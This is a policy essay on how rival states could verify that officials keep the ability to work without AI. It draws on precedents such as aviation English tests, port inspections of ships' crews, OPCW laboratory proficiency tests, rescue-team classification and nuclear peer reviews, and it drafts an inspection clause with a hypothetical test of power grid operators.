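Charles Alderson, a language-testing researcher at Lancaster University, asked organisations that ran aviation English tests how they had designed and checked them. In *A Survey of Aviation English Tests* (2010), he concluded that there could be little confidence in the reliability or validity of several of them, and he called for outside monitoring. His team was then working on validating ELPAC, a test from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, so it had a connection to the market it surveyed. Even so, the providers of the tests he criticised had been unable to supply convincing evidence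 of quality, although they had good reason to do so.

ICAO has since published more detailed guidance on test design, and speech recordings with agreed ratings that examiners can use to check their own grading. It also set up a voluntary test review service that endorsed ELPAC. These measures help examiners apply the scale consistently, but they don't require a state to choose a good test.

Researchers can compare two tests by giving both to the same people. Suppose 200 visa officials take both states' tests, with half taking each test first. If 130 pass both, 20 fail both, 40 pass only the first and 10 pass only the second, the first test is easier. If the tests were equally hard, the 50 officials who passed only one would split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 times. The states could then adjust a pass mark. They would still need to find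 out whether the 10 officials who passed only the harder test were unlucky on the easier one or had a skill it didn't test.

### US audits of commercial driving licences

Similar problems arise inside one country. US federal rules set minimum standards for licences to drive large trucks and buses. The states test drivers and issue the licences, and each state accepts licences issued by the others.

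In June 2025 the US Department of Transportation began a nationwide audit of non-domiciled licences, which states issue to foreign nationals without permanent residence. It reported that more than a quarter of the Californian licences it sampled were improper, and in November California notified about 17,000 drivers that it would cancel their licences. In December the department said New York had issued 107 of 200 sampled licences unlawfully. If the sample was random, the share of all New York's non-domiciled licences that were issued unlawfully was probably between 47% and 60%. In January 2026 the department said it was withholding about $160 million from California because the state had delayed the cancellations.

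A common fault was that the licence remained valid after the driver's permission to stay in the country had expired. Both states disputed the department's account of their conduct. The audits checked records rather than driving, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the drivers could handle a truck. A state could have put the correct dates on every licence and still issued them to drivers who had bribed the examiner.

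When a state lets outside organisations give driving tests, federal rules require it to check each organisation at least every two years. The state can send employees to pose as candidates, have its own examiner grade alongside the outside one, or retest some of the drivers who passed. Any of these checks could reveal false passes that an audit of records would miss.

The choice of what to audit was also political, since the department focused on immigrants' licences during a wider dispute with these states over immigration. Rivals could likewise use audits to embarrass each other, so the parties to an agreement on AI should fix the sampling method and the questions before they know which answers will hurt the other side.

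### A common standard, a common test or a common examiner

Countries or firms that want comparable certificates can share a standard, a test or examiners. Sharing more of the process makes results easier to compare but costs more.

| What the parties share | Main costs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard, with audits of each side's system | Negotiating the text and paying a small team of auditors | Missing subjects, poor equipment and weak procedures | Easy tests, lenient grading and false passes with good paperwork |
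| The test | Writing, translating and protecting new cases for every round | Tests that are easier on one side | Cheating and lenient grading |
| The examiner | Salaries, travel and access to sensitive workplaces | Lenient grading and unearned certificates, among the people tested | Weak people outside the sample, and faults in the standard itself |

The seafarers' convention (STCW), the English requirement and the US driving licences all depend mainly on a common standard. A common standard is the obvious place to start because each side can keep its own schools and laws. But the parties should include numerical limits, which the STCW criterion for position-fixing lacks.

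A common test is harder to arrange between countries than between rival firms in the same industry. Visa rules differ from country to country, so officials would need test cases that depend on skills both countries require, such as noticing an altered bank statement. A leak would also compromise the test in both countries. Two insurers can judge the same imaginary claim, and their regulator could supply the examiners.

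Common examiners would be very expensive if they had to test everyone. Testing each of the Philippines' 169,485 licensed officers once every five years would require about 33,900 tests a year. If each examiner gave one test a day for 220 working days a year, that country alone would need 154 full-time examiners.

Testing a sample would cost far less. If a fifth of a large group is below standard, testing 22 people and retesting those who fail gives a 95% chance that at least one person fails both tests, under the error rates assumed earlier for visa officials. Testing 22 recent graduates from each of the 83 Philippine colleges would take 1,826 tests, about eight examiners' work for a year, plus the retests. Even if every graduate were competent, someone would fail both tests by chance at about four colleges, so a single confirmed failure should lead to more tests rather than a penalty.

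The most practical arrangement is probably for each state to keep certifying its own people against a common standard, while joint examiners give a common test to a random sample of them. If a state had passed nearly everyone and the joint examiners failed a third of the sample, other states would have good reason to doubt the remaining certificates, even if every audit of the state's paperwork had been clean.

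## How foreign inspectors already test human competence

Foreigners already judge one another's ships' crews, chemists, rescue teams and reactor operators, so there is some precedent for joint examiners from rival states. A port inspector can ask an officer on a foreign ship to demonstrate a skill on the spot. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples to laboratories in rival countries and publishes their grades. Foreign peers mark rescue teams as they search simulated rubble, and nuclear operators watch each other's crews in simulators. These systems differ mainly in who can insist on a test and what happens after a bad result.

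### Port inspections of ships' crews

Regulation I/4 of the STCW convention, the treaty on seafarers' certificates, lets a state check the crews of foreign merchant ships in its ports. Inspectors in Europe and Canada follow *Certification of Seafarers and Manning Requirements* (2024), an instruction from the Paris MoU, a group of maritime authorities that inspect ships under common rules.

Foreign inspectors begin with documents, checking that the seafarers hold the right certificates and that the crew's size and qualifications meet the flag state's requirements. The certificates count as evidence of competence, so if they are in order, this part of the inspection normally ends there.

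To test anyone, the inspector needs clear grounds, which means specific evidence of a problem. An article of a 2008 EU directive, *Port State control procedures*, lists the events that can provide them:

- the ship has had a collision, run aground or become stranded
- it has illegally discharged a substance
- the crew has manoeuvred it erratically or unsafely
- the crew is otherwise operating it in a way that endangers people, property or the environment, or compromises security
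- somebody on board obtained a certificate by fraud or is using another person's
- the flag state, or the country that issued a crew member's certificate, has not ratified the convention

The inspector can then have a seafarer demonstrate the relevant skill at the place of duty, such as the bridge or the engine room. This may include responding to an emergency, within the limits of the seafarer's job. The Paris MoU confines the test to skills related to the event, so an oil discharge would presumably not justify a test of chart reading. Inspectors must also use the methods and criteria in the mandatory part of the STCW Code, so they can't invent a harsher standard for a rival's crew. They still must use their own judgment where a criterion lacks figures, as the one for position-fixing does.

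A failed demonstration alone does not justify detaining a ship under the STCW convention. The Paris MoU allows detention under that convention only if one of these deficiencies remains uncorrected and poses a danger:

- a seafarer lacks a valid certificate or the necessary paperwork
- the crew does not meet the flag state's manning requirements
- the watch arrangements do not meet the flag state's requirements
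- nobody on a watch is qualified to operate essential equipment
- the ship cannot provide watchkeepers who are rested and fit for duty

Inspectors can therefore detain a ship because an excellent officer's certificate has expired, but not because an officer with valid papers fails the demonstration. They can still record a deficiency, and they must immediately stop any operation being carried out by a seafarer who is not qualified for it.

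A failure can also lead to detention indirectly, by prompting the inspector to ask the issuing state whether the certificate is genuine. Evidence of fraud is enough to hold the ship. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, separately requires ports to hold a ship whose crew is unfamiliar with essential safety procedures until the problem is fixed. A ship may therefore be held because its crew cannot launch a lifeboat, even if all their certificates are valid.

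One rule gives flag states a reason to cooperate. If an inspector questions a ship's manning and the flag state does not answer before the inspection ends, the lack of an answer counts as clear grounds for a more detailed inspection. Without such a rule, a state could avoid scrutiny by ignoring the inspector.

The STCW convention exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, so port inspections set no precedent for testing military officers, whose decisions rivals might most want humans to keep making.

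Waiting for clear grounds makes some sense in shipping, where incompetence tends to produce collisions and groundings that outsiders can see. It would work badly for officials who use AI, because officials who have lost their skills cause no accidents as long as the software decides well. An inspector who had to wait for evidence of a problem would probably arrive after the software had failed.

### How the OPCW tests chemical laboratories

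The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, sends the suspicious samples its inspectors collect to designated laboratories for analysis. A state accused of using nerve gas will dispute the analysis if it has any reason to doubt the laboratories, so the laboratories need a reputation that even hostile governments accept.

Laboratories earn OPCW designation through proficiency tests, in which several laboratories analyse the same samples without knowing the contents. Any laboratory in a member state can apply, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. To qualify, a laboratory must have outside accreditation and have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Its last three grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B, according to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). To keep its designation, it must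 normally take a test at least once every calendar year.

Laboratories from two member states help run each test. In the 58th, held from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the results, according to the OPCW (2026). Both received an A for this work. Twenty-five other laboratories took the test for a grade, and five took it on a trial basis.

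The basic rules come from OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997):

1. The laboratory receives the samples with an explanation of the scenario, as it would in a real investigation.
2. It has 15 calendar days to identify the relevant chemicals. It must use at least two different techniques, and their results must agree.
3. It submits all its supporting data and explains the basis for each identification, such as a comparison with a known standard.
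4. It gains a point for each chemical it identifies correctly and loses a point for each one it misses.
5. If it reports any chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there, it fails the whole test.

The last rule is severe, probably because a false positive in a real case could lead to a false accusation against a state. It also stops a laboratory from raising its score by listing everything it suspects. An equivalent test for visa officials would fail anyone who flags a single genuine application. That would be too harsh for people who judge hundreds of files, but it suits a laboratory that has two weeks to check a few samples.

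The OPCW (2025) grades laboratories by the number of chemicals they identify. A laboratory gets an A for finding all of them, a B for missing one, a C for finding more than it misses and a D for finding fewer than half. It gets an F for a false positive and an F with an asterisk for a late report.

A correct answer without sufficient data counts as a miss. In the 58th test, Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but did not provide enough data to support any of them, and received a D. This requirement also makes leaked answers less useful, because a laboratory that had them would still have to produce convincing measurements.

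The standard is so strict that a good laboratory can lose its designation through bad luck. Suppose a laboratory identifies each chemical 95% of the time, each test has seven chemicals, and it never reports a false positive. If its misses are independent, it will get an A about 70% of the time and a B about 26% of the time. Its last three grades will meet the requirement only 72% of the time (0.698³ + 3 × 0.698² × 0.257).

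Any laboratory that makes an error must report the cause and the remedy before it may enter another test. A designated laboratory whose record falls short can be suspended or lose its designation. In either case, the OPCW sends it no more real samples until it recovers.

### Low grades for allied laboratories

According to the OPCW, there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 states in March 2026, down from 30 in 25 states in August 2024 (OPCW, 2024). The United States, Russia and China have two each, and Iran has one. Four of the 29 are suspended. The OPCW does not name them, but it publishes every laboratory's grades, and only four have recent grades that fall short of the requirement: the laboratories of Japan, Poland and Romania, and one of India's two.

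The grades show no sign that examiners favour their allies. In the 56th test, Britain's Porton Down laboratory prepared the samples and a Brazilian army laboratory evaluated the results. Denmark, Romania and Türkiye, all NATO allies of Britain, received D's, and Japan received a C. Both Russian laboratories received A's, as did the Chinese and Pakistani ones. In the 58th test, Italy received a C and Hungary a D, while the laboratories of Russia, China and Iran all received A's. British and American laboratories also did well.

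These results would be hard to explain if the examiners were rewarding friends. But the grades are weaker evidence that participants are honest, because each laboratory analyses the samples on its own premises and the scoring rules rely on data rather than observers. A government could bring in its best chemists from elsewhere for two weeks, or let its laboratories compare answers.

The difficulty also varies from one test to the next. In the 56th test, seven of the 23 competing laboratories that reported on time received an A, and the other 16 all missed the same chemical. In the 58th, 12 of 25 received an A. Most designated laboratories enter only one of the two tests held each year, so their records depend partly on which one they choose.

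A poor grade can count against a laboratory for more than a year. Poland's suspended laboratory received a C in the 57th test. It entered the 58th on a trial basis and identified all seven chemicals, but trial participants receive no grade. The C will remain among its last three grades until it completes three more graded tests, which takes about 18 months at two tests a year.

Several of these laboratories, including Japan's and one of Russia's, belong to armed forces. Governments that exempt their warships from port inspections therefore let rivals grade their military chemists and publish the results. They may find this easier to accept because samples are sent to the laboratories, so inspectors don't have to visit. The grade also reveals only how well a laboratory identifies chemicals, which most governments are glad to advertise.

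### How foreign peers classify rescue teams

After a major earthquake, a government may receive offers of help from dozens of foreign rescue teams and have no time to find out which are competent. The International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG), a network under the United Nations, classifies teams in advance. Until 2005, teams classified themselves. By 2020, INSARAG had classified 56 teams from 44 countries and organisations (Moore and Denny, 2020, *INSARAG External Classification and Reclassification (IEC/IER) Review*).

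Rescue teams volunteer for classification. Each team chooses an experienced mentor to help it prepare, then works through a simulated disaster lasting 36 hours. Peers from other countries, known as classifiers, watch how the team manages the operation, finds and frees victims, gives medical care and keeps itself supplied. The classifiers' own governments or organisations nominate them and pay their costs.

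The classifiers mark each item on a checklist green, yellow or red. Yellow means the team meets the minimum standard but needs to improve, and red means it falls below the standard. A team with a red item has to work out a plan with the classifiers and its mentor to correct it. Teams that pass must go through the process again after five years.

Rival countries contribute to the same pool of examiners. People from the United States, China and Russia filled 44 of the 354 classifier places between 2015 and 2019. The exercise is also closer to the real task than the tests in the other three systems, because a team that has to work through the night will find it hard to hide poor organisation or a shortage of trained people.

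Moore and Denny concluded that the process was fit for purpose, and nearly everyone they interviewed praised it. But the interviewees came mainly from INSARAG's working groups and established teams, who had an interest in the value of their own classifications. Their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise because they had little to gain from criticizing the process.

Many exercises were too easy. Classifiers reported that some teams knew the site and the scenario well, and that some props seemed built to earn good marks on the checklist. Some organisers refused to change an exercise because the team had rehearsed it and a change would disrupt the team's rhythm, so the exercise showed little beyond what the team had practised.

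Classifiers were also reluctant to mark anything red because the team might then fail or have to wait for its classification. Some may have been thinking ahead to when foreign peers would judge their own teams. Mentors, who had spent months preparing a team and had their reputations at stake, sometimes coached it during the exercise.

The standard varied with the people applying it. The number of classifiers at exercises for the largest type of team ranged from five to 11, and some classifiers had poor English or did not know the guidelines well. INSARAG trained the leaders of classification teams and the mentors, but left governments to prepare the other classifiers.

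Some teams struggled to maintain search dogs, which the largest teams must have, and focused on them only for the classification. Nobody routinely checked whether a team had corrected its weaknesses until the next exercise five years later. Teams had also gone to disasters in Indonesia in 2009, Haiti in 2010 and Nepal in 2015 in breach of the guidelines or of their classification. As of 2020, INSARAG had not issued a warning or revoked any team's status.

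The review sensibly suggests countering rehearsed exercises by letting classifiers design a new task after they visit the site on the first day. The suggestion was for teams seeking reclassification, but it would help whenever the people being tested also organise the test. The examiners would need enough time and equipment to build the task safely, so they could probably replace only part of a 36-hour exercise.

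### How nuclear operators observe each other's crews

The nuclear industry formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the 1986 Chernobyl accident convinced it that an accident at one plant harms all the others. Membership is voluntary, but Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, noted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past* that every commercial operator had joined. Members must host reviews by their peers every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer Review*.

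WANO also reviews new reactors before they start, and its guideline for plant managers, *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), describes the process. The company requests the review 18 to 24 months ahead. Reviewers with experience in operations watch the company's crews work in a simulator, and a larger team spends a few weeks at the plant observing work and interviewing staff. Typical serious findings include weak crew performance and ineffective shift managers. The company should correct any finding that threatens nuclear safety before it loads fuel or starts the first chain reaction.

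WANO has no legal power to stop a start-up, so it depends on the company to act, or on a regulator if the company has shown it the results. If the start-up is interrupted for more than a year after a review, WANO may conduct a new one.

The simulator sessions are called crew performance observations. In China, WANO used them at seven new reactors owned by China National Nuclear Power between January 2014 and March 2016, according to Smith in *CNNP establishes CPO team to improve Operator performance*. Observers focused particularly on how crews responded to sudden changes and complicated conditions.

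The company then set up a group of experts to improve its operators' skills. They trained staff in responding to alarms, controlling the chain reaction and leading a shift. They also observed crews themselves at the Sanmen, Hainan and Fuqing plants in 2016. Smith was a communications manager at WANO and gives no scores, so we can't tell how much the crews improved. But the company apparently found outside observation useful enough to copy.

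When WANO's experts could not travel during the pandemic, they took part remotely in a review of the Tianwan 6 reactor in China while local experts carried out the on-site part, according to World Nuclear News' *Pre-startup peer review conducted remotely at Chinese reactor*. This arrangement is acceptable if the aim is to help the plant, but in an inspection between rivals, the inspected side would control what the foreign inspectors saw.

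### Why WANO keeps its findings confidential

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO's governors debated whether to publish their reviews and decided not to. Prozesky defended the decision in a 2017 World Nuclear News interview, *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. He argued that reviewers can be more forthright in private, and that plant staff would be less open about their weaknesses if the findings were published. Outsiders with a legitimate reason can see the findings if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

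WANO also gives each plant a confidential rating that shows its chief executive how the plant compares with the rest of the industry, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). At closed meetings, chief executives see how their competitors are performing, so a weak plant faces pressure from people who understand the problem.

The same protection extends to individuals. WANO treats a poor performance as a sign of wider problems with training or management. The people involved should remain anonymous, and the company should not use reviewers' notes to discipline them. Operators therefore have less reason to hide mistakes, but nobody can use the notes to check whether a particular person is competent.

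Operators have publicised favourable results despite confidentiality, which Prozesky said covered good findings as well as bad ones. In July 2026, Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, announced that a WANO review of its floating power plant had found fewer areas for improvement than the previous one, in 2022. The plant's director said the findings put it on a par with Russia's best plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining problems were minor without seeing the two reviews.

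News from Belarus was similarly one-sided. The state news agency BelTA reported in *Professionalism of Belarusian nuclear power plant personnel praised* that a Chinese adviser from WANO's Moscow Centre watched a Belarusian control room crew in its simulator and praised the staff's skill. The visit was preliminary, and the staff also learned how crew observations work. The praise may have been deserved, but a plant would not have passed harsh criticism on to the press.

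### How the four systems compare

| System | Who tests whom | What leads to a test | Who sees the result | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port inspections | The port state tests crews of foreign merchant ships | Clear grounds, such as a collision | The public can look up a ship's deficiencies online | A recorded deficiency, and sometimes detention under other rules |
| OPCW proficiency tests | Laboratories from member states prepare and evaluate tests for others | The laboratory wants designation, and must take a test every year to keep it | Everyone, since the OPCW publishes the grades | Suspension or loss of designation |
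| INSARAG classification | Foreign peers judge a rescue team | The team's request, and reclassification after five years | The public can see which teams have the status | A plan to correct the problem and a delay in gaining the status |
| WANO observations | Staff from other nuclear operators watch reactor crews | Membership obligations | The plant's owner, and outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement | Pressure from peers to correct the problem |

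Only port inspectors can test people who have not volunteered in some way, because the ship's operator wants to use the port. The other three systems are largely voluntary or offer a status that participants want. A laboratory that expects to fail can stop entering OPCW tests, and its government loses some prestige, whereas a state that failed a test under a delegation limit would be accused of breaking its word. Russia, Iran and the United States all enter OPCW tests, but this is only weak evidence that they would accept tests under a delegation limit.

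The OPCW has given bad grades much more readily than INSARAG's classifiers did. One reason is that its examiners know which chemicals they put in the samples, while a classifier has to decide whether a team has shored up a wall well enough. The OPCW's evaluators also work from written reports and don't have to deliver bad news to colleagues who have been awake for 36 hours. Tests with known answers should therefore be easier to grade honestly than tests of leadership or teamwork.

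WANO keeps its results confidential so that plants will admit their faults and fix them. The OPCW discloses its grades because it wants every member state to trust a laboratory's analysis, which would be difficult if the grades were secret. Rivals checking a promise are in a similar position to the OPCW's member states, since each side would at least have to learn whether the other had passed.

None of the four systems verifies a limit on automation. The OPCW tests a whole laboratory, including its instruments and databases, and a correct identification earns the same point whether a chemist or a computer program interpreted the data. Some of Moore and Denny's interviewees wanted rescue teams to have more chances to show off drones and other new technology. WANO watches crews use their plant's existing controls, and Prozesky acknowledged that computerised control rooms had made it harder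 to assess crews' performance.

Port inspections come closest to testing unaided competence. The STCW tables still require deck officers to be able to find a ship's position from the sun and stars, so an inspector investigating a grounding could perhaps ask an officer to demonstrate this without satellite navigation.

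## Writing a competence inspection into an agreement on AI

On 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced something close to a delegation limit with China. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions.

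Neither account describes a way to check the promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that states could ban some military uses of AI if they clearly defined the banned uses and could verify each other's compliance. The Shenzhen promise doesn't yet meet either condition. An officer who approves a strike after a one-second glance counts as "involved", and Bessent did not define a "major" action. The two countries had not agreed on a glossary of AI terms by October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025).

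An older promise has the same gap. In 2024 the two countries agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that the leaders have their governments work out how to implement and verify the commitment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, was still recommending in May that experts settle the concrete details of implementation.

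The two governments have a forum where they could discuss inspections. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A government that dislikes outside rules may not welcome foreign examiners, even under a deal between two countries rather than a global one.

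### What existing proposals would inspect

Researchers have published detailed plans for verifying agreements on AI, most of which concern computers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a state first declares what it uses its large AI data centres for. Inspectors check that the declared work took place as described and that the state has no hidden data centres. They could draw on six kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

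This system would verify compliance with rules on models, data and code, such as safety tests for new models, disclosure of the computing power used in training, and restrictions on models built for military purposes. None of these examples concerns what people can do without AI or which decisions they make. Inspectors would interview staff to find out what the computers had been doing, not to test anyone's skill.

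Baker and colleagues also consider only computing work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. They acknowledge that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. Small systems are probably also enough to screen visa applications, so a state could obey every rule on large data centres and still let a small model decide every application.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter about chips. If inspectors could not verify that chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors might stay on site to check that the chips stayed off. But the treaty is meant to prevent dangerous new training, so it allows existing services such as ChatGPT to continue, and a ministry could hand every decision to one of those services without breaking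 the treaty.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of the verification approaches it reviews need years of research before they can be used. A competence inspection needs examiners, test cases and a secure room, so it could start much sooner.

The closest published idea is domestic and doesn't include observation by a rival state. *Human Agency in the Age of AI* (Jordan, 2026) proposes that members of selected American professions periodically demonstrate competence without AI. Doctors, for example, would have to diagnose patients unaided to renew their certification. Jordan also proposes routine drills with the AI switched off wherever its failure could be catastrophic.

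### A draft clause

A clause that gave rivals this right could read as follows:

1. Each party lists the decisions that its people must be able to make without AI, and the posts responsible for them.
2. Each party gives the inspectors a roster of everyone who holds those posts. The inspectors may add anyone they find doing the work.
3. The inspectors may make four visits a year without giving a reason, and further visits if they have clear grounds.
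4. They give two hours' notice.
5. One examiner from each party grades every test. A neutral examiner settles disagreements from a recording.
6. The host may cover screens, close rooms and insist on invented cases. It may not choose the candidates or refuse the test.
7. The other party learns how many people took the test and how many failed it twice. The public learns only whether the host met the standard.
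8. A host that falls short has 90 days to retrain its staff before a new draw.
9. If it falls short again, its staff must do the job without AI for a fixed share of their shifts until they pass.

The list could instead name job titles, which are easier to look up, but a state could then rename a post to remove it from the list. A short list would be easier to negotiate, but it would also make it easier to move decisions to an office that the agreement doesn't cover. Jordan's examples of the most critical fields, which include nuclear command, biological threats and risks to the whole financial system, would be a sensible first draft. Negotiators would probably drop nuclear command first.

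The host is the obvious choice to write the roster because it knows its own staff. Inspectors could compile a more reliable one from payroll and building records, but they would learn much more about the host's organisation in the process. A compromise is to let inspectors add names to the host's roster.

Inspecting only when there are clear grounds would cost less, but each visit would amount to an accusation, and there may be no sign that skills have been lost until the AI fails. Hosts will want several days' notice to put away secret papers and find staff to cover for the candidates. Two hours' notice leaves little time to coach anyone, but it is realistic only if the inspectors already live in the host country, because otherwise their visa applications and flights would alert the host.

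Neutral examiners could do all the grading, and would have less reason to spy or to favour either side. But the two governments may not have much confidence in them, and few neutral countries have experts on a rival's air defences. If each party supplies an examiner, each government has someone in the room whom it believes.

Protecting secrets matters because states have historically insisted that verification not leak information that endangers their security, as Baker and colleagues point out. But without a limit on the right to protect secrets, a host could declare the whole building secret. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. The clause should likewise count a refused test as a failed one.

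Publishing everything would put the most pressure on a weak state and let third countries judge for themselves, but it would also help anyone planning an attack. Complete secrecy would encourage candour, but citizens would have to take their government's word for the result.

Ninety days is probably enough to restore skills that have slipped, but not to train new staff. A longer period would allow better training, but would leave the host unable to take over from its AI for longer. Sanctions would deter neglect more strongly than compulsory unaided shifts, but they would also make a false fail far more damaging and cheating more worthwhile. The unaided shifts at least address the problem the test revealed. If a state refuses to carry them out, the other party can only suspend its own obligations.

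### A hypothetical test of power grid operators

The states and figures in this example are invented. States A and B both use AI to forecast electricity demand, schedule power stations and reroute power when a line fails. Each has promised that its operators could run the grid without these tools. State A declares a roster of 600 operators at ten control centres, each with five crews of 12 who take turns on 12-hour shifts.

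At 4 am, B's inspectors, who live in A, announce a visit. By 6 am they are at all ten centres, where they photograph everyone at the desks and everyone arriving for the day shift. They draw three people from each day crew, 30 in all, and night crew members stay on to cover for them. A large roster would normally require drawing only 22 people, but the inspectors draw more because members of the same crew tend to share the same gaps.

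A map of A's real grid would help an attacker, so the test uses an imaginary network. Operators in both countries may practise on this network all year, and the examiners change the events each time. Candidates have meter readings, a telephone and printed procedures, but no AI.

In the standard part of the test, a power line fails and the load on a neighbouring line rises to 115% of its rating. The operator has 15 minutes to bring the load below 100% by adjusting power stations, without cutting off any customers. In the unexpected part, the readings from one substation freeze while the screen still looks normal. The operator has 20 minutes to notice that these readings no longer match those from neighbouring substations.

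Seven of the 30 operators fail. Within three days, different examiners retest them with new events, and four fail again. Under the agreement, if one or two operators fail both tests, another draw is held, and if three or more do, the state is found to have fallen short.

State A's result is unlikely to be bad luck. If competent operators fail each test 5% of the time and the two results are independent, a fully competent staff would produce four or more double failures about once in a million inspections. Even if half of the competent operators who fail once fail again, perhaps from nerves, the chance is about 0.6%. State A therefore has 90 days to retrain its operators, and the next draw includes all of them, not just the four who failed.

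The test is less reliable at catching a weak state than at clearing a competent one. If a fifth of A's operators were below standard and the test failed 80% of them each time, the inspectors would see three or more double failures in about 77% of inspections. In about 98%, they would see at least one double failure and so make another draw. Shared gaps within crews would lower both figures somewhat.

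State B takes the same test later and could use any of A's tricks. It also has opportunities to cheat as the inspecting side.

| Evasion | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The host reclassifies weak operators as trainees or contractors | Their names appear in the logs of orders to power stations but not on the roster |
| The host brings in better operators after the 4 am announcement | The people at work do not match a duty list that the host sealed the week before |
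| The host hides AI inside a permitted tool, such as the meter display | Operators used to its advice do badly on the examiners' own computers |
| The host drills its staff only on the standard events | Scores are high on the failed line and low on the frozen readings |
| The inspecting side fails competent operators to embarrass the host | The neutral examiner, grading the recordings, passes them |
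| The inspecting side uses the visit to spy | Its inspectors ask questions or take photographs that have nothing to do with the test |

Collusion would be harder to detect. If both governments would rather automate their grids completely, each may grade the other's operators leniently, and neither will complain. The neutral examiner should therefore regrade a random sample of tests, including tests whose results the two sides agreed on.

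### Why a state might accept inspections, or refuse them

Competence inspections are easier for states to accept than disarmament or limits on AI development, because a state that trains its grid operators is safer whatever its rival does. If a state destroys its missiles, it is worse off if its rival secretly keeps some, and Baker and colleagues note that one-sided restraint in AI development could also put a state at a disadvantage.

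Jordan calls this reserve of human ability "strategic depth" and compares it to the spare capacity that countries keep in their armed forces and energy systems. The US Navy found that its officers were losing the ability to navigate by the stars, and it brought the subject back into training in 2015 without any treaty. Jordan also cites the $52.7 billion that the United States committed to rebuilding its chip industry as evidence that lost abilities cost more to restore than to keep. That comparison is looser, since much of the money pays for factories.

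But if states already had enough reason to keep their staff competent, they would not need an agreement. States may instead let skills fade while the AI works, as organisations can in Gan and Gan's model. An inspection would give officials who want to fund training an argument against those who want to cut it.

The direct cost of unaided practice and tests is modest. If each of A's 600 operators spent five days a year on them, the total would be 3,000 working days, or about 14 full-time jobs. Running the real grid without AI could cost much more, because operators working by hand might burn more fuel or make more mistakes.

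A bad result is also useful to an enemy. When B learns that A has fallen short, it knows that an attack on A's AI tools would do unusual damage for at least the next 90 days. A state that expects to pass has a reason to welcome inspection, because rivals will see from a good result that such an attack would achieve little. The states with the weakest staff will therefore resist inspection most, and their rivals can take that resistance as a sign of weakness.

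Military posts are the hardest to inspect. The Shenzhen promise is about military decisions, but few armed forces would let a rival into a command centre. Officers could instead judge invented cases at a neutral site, much as military laboratories already analyse samples for the OPCW. The roster could list officers by number to conceal their identities, and inspectors could draw the numbers. The inspectors could not then tell whether the officer who arrived was the one on duty at home. Such a test could show that a state has some competent officers, but not that they hold the posts that matter, so civilian roles are a better place to begin.

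### Adding practice rules and decision records

Competence inspections alone can't enforce a delegation limit, because all 600 of A's operators could pass while AI ran the grid every hour of the year.

For work organised in shifts, a recency rule can limit delegation as well as keep people in practice. The parties can set the share of shifts run without AI by choosing how many each crew must work unaided. Each of A's control centres has about 182 shifts in a quarter. If each of its five crews had to work two of them without AI, people would run the centre unaided for ten shifts, or 5.5% of the time. Requiring eighteen shifts per crew would raise the share to about half.

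State A could log a shift as unaided while leaving the AI on. But power stations keep their own records of the instructions they receive, and instructions from software that adjusts dozens of stations every minute follow a different pattern from those given by 12 people over the telephone. If a fifth of the logged shifts were false and each check exposed 80% of the false ones, checking 18 shifts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

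Neither the tests nor the shift logs would show who made the decisions while the AI was on. If the agreement requires a person to decide on every major rerouting of power, inspectors also have to sample those decisions and test the operators named in the records.

Decision records contain the secrets a host most wants to protect, so a host may never sign an agreement that demands them. The parties could start with tests and shift logs, and add decision records once they have some experience of each other's inspectors. Until then, they should promise only what they can check. The Shenzhen agreement's promise that a human will be involved in every major operation would become a promise that the officers who approve such operations can judge them without AI.
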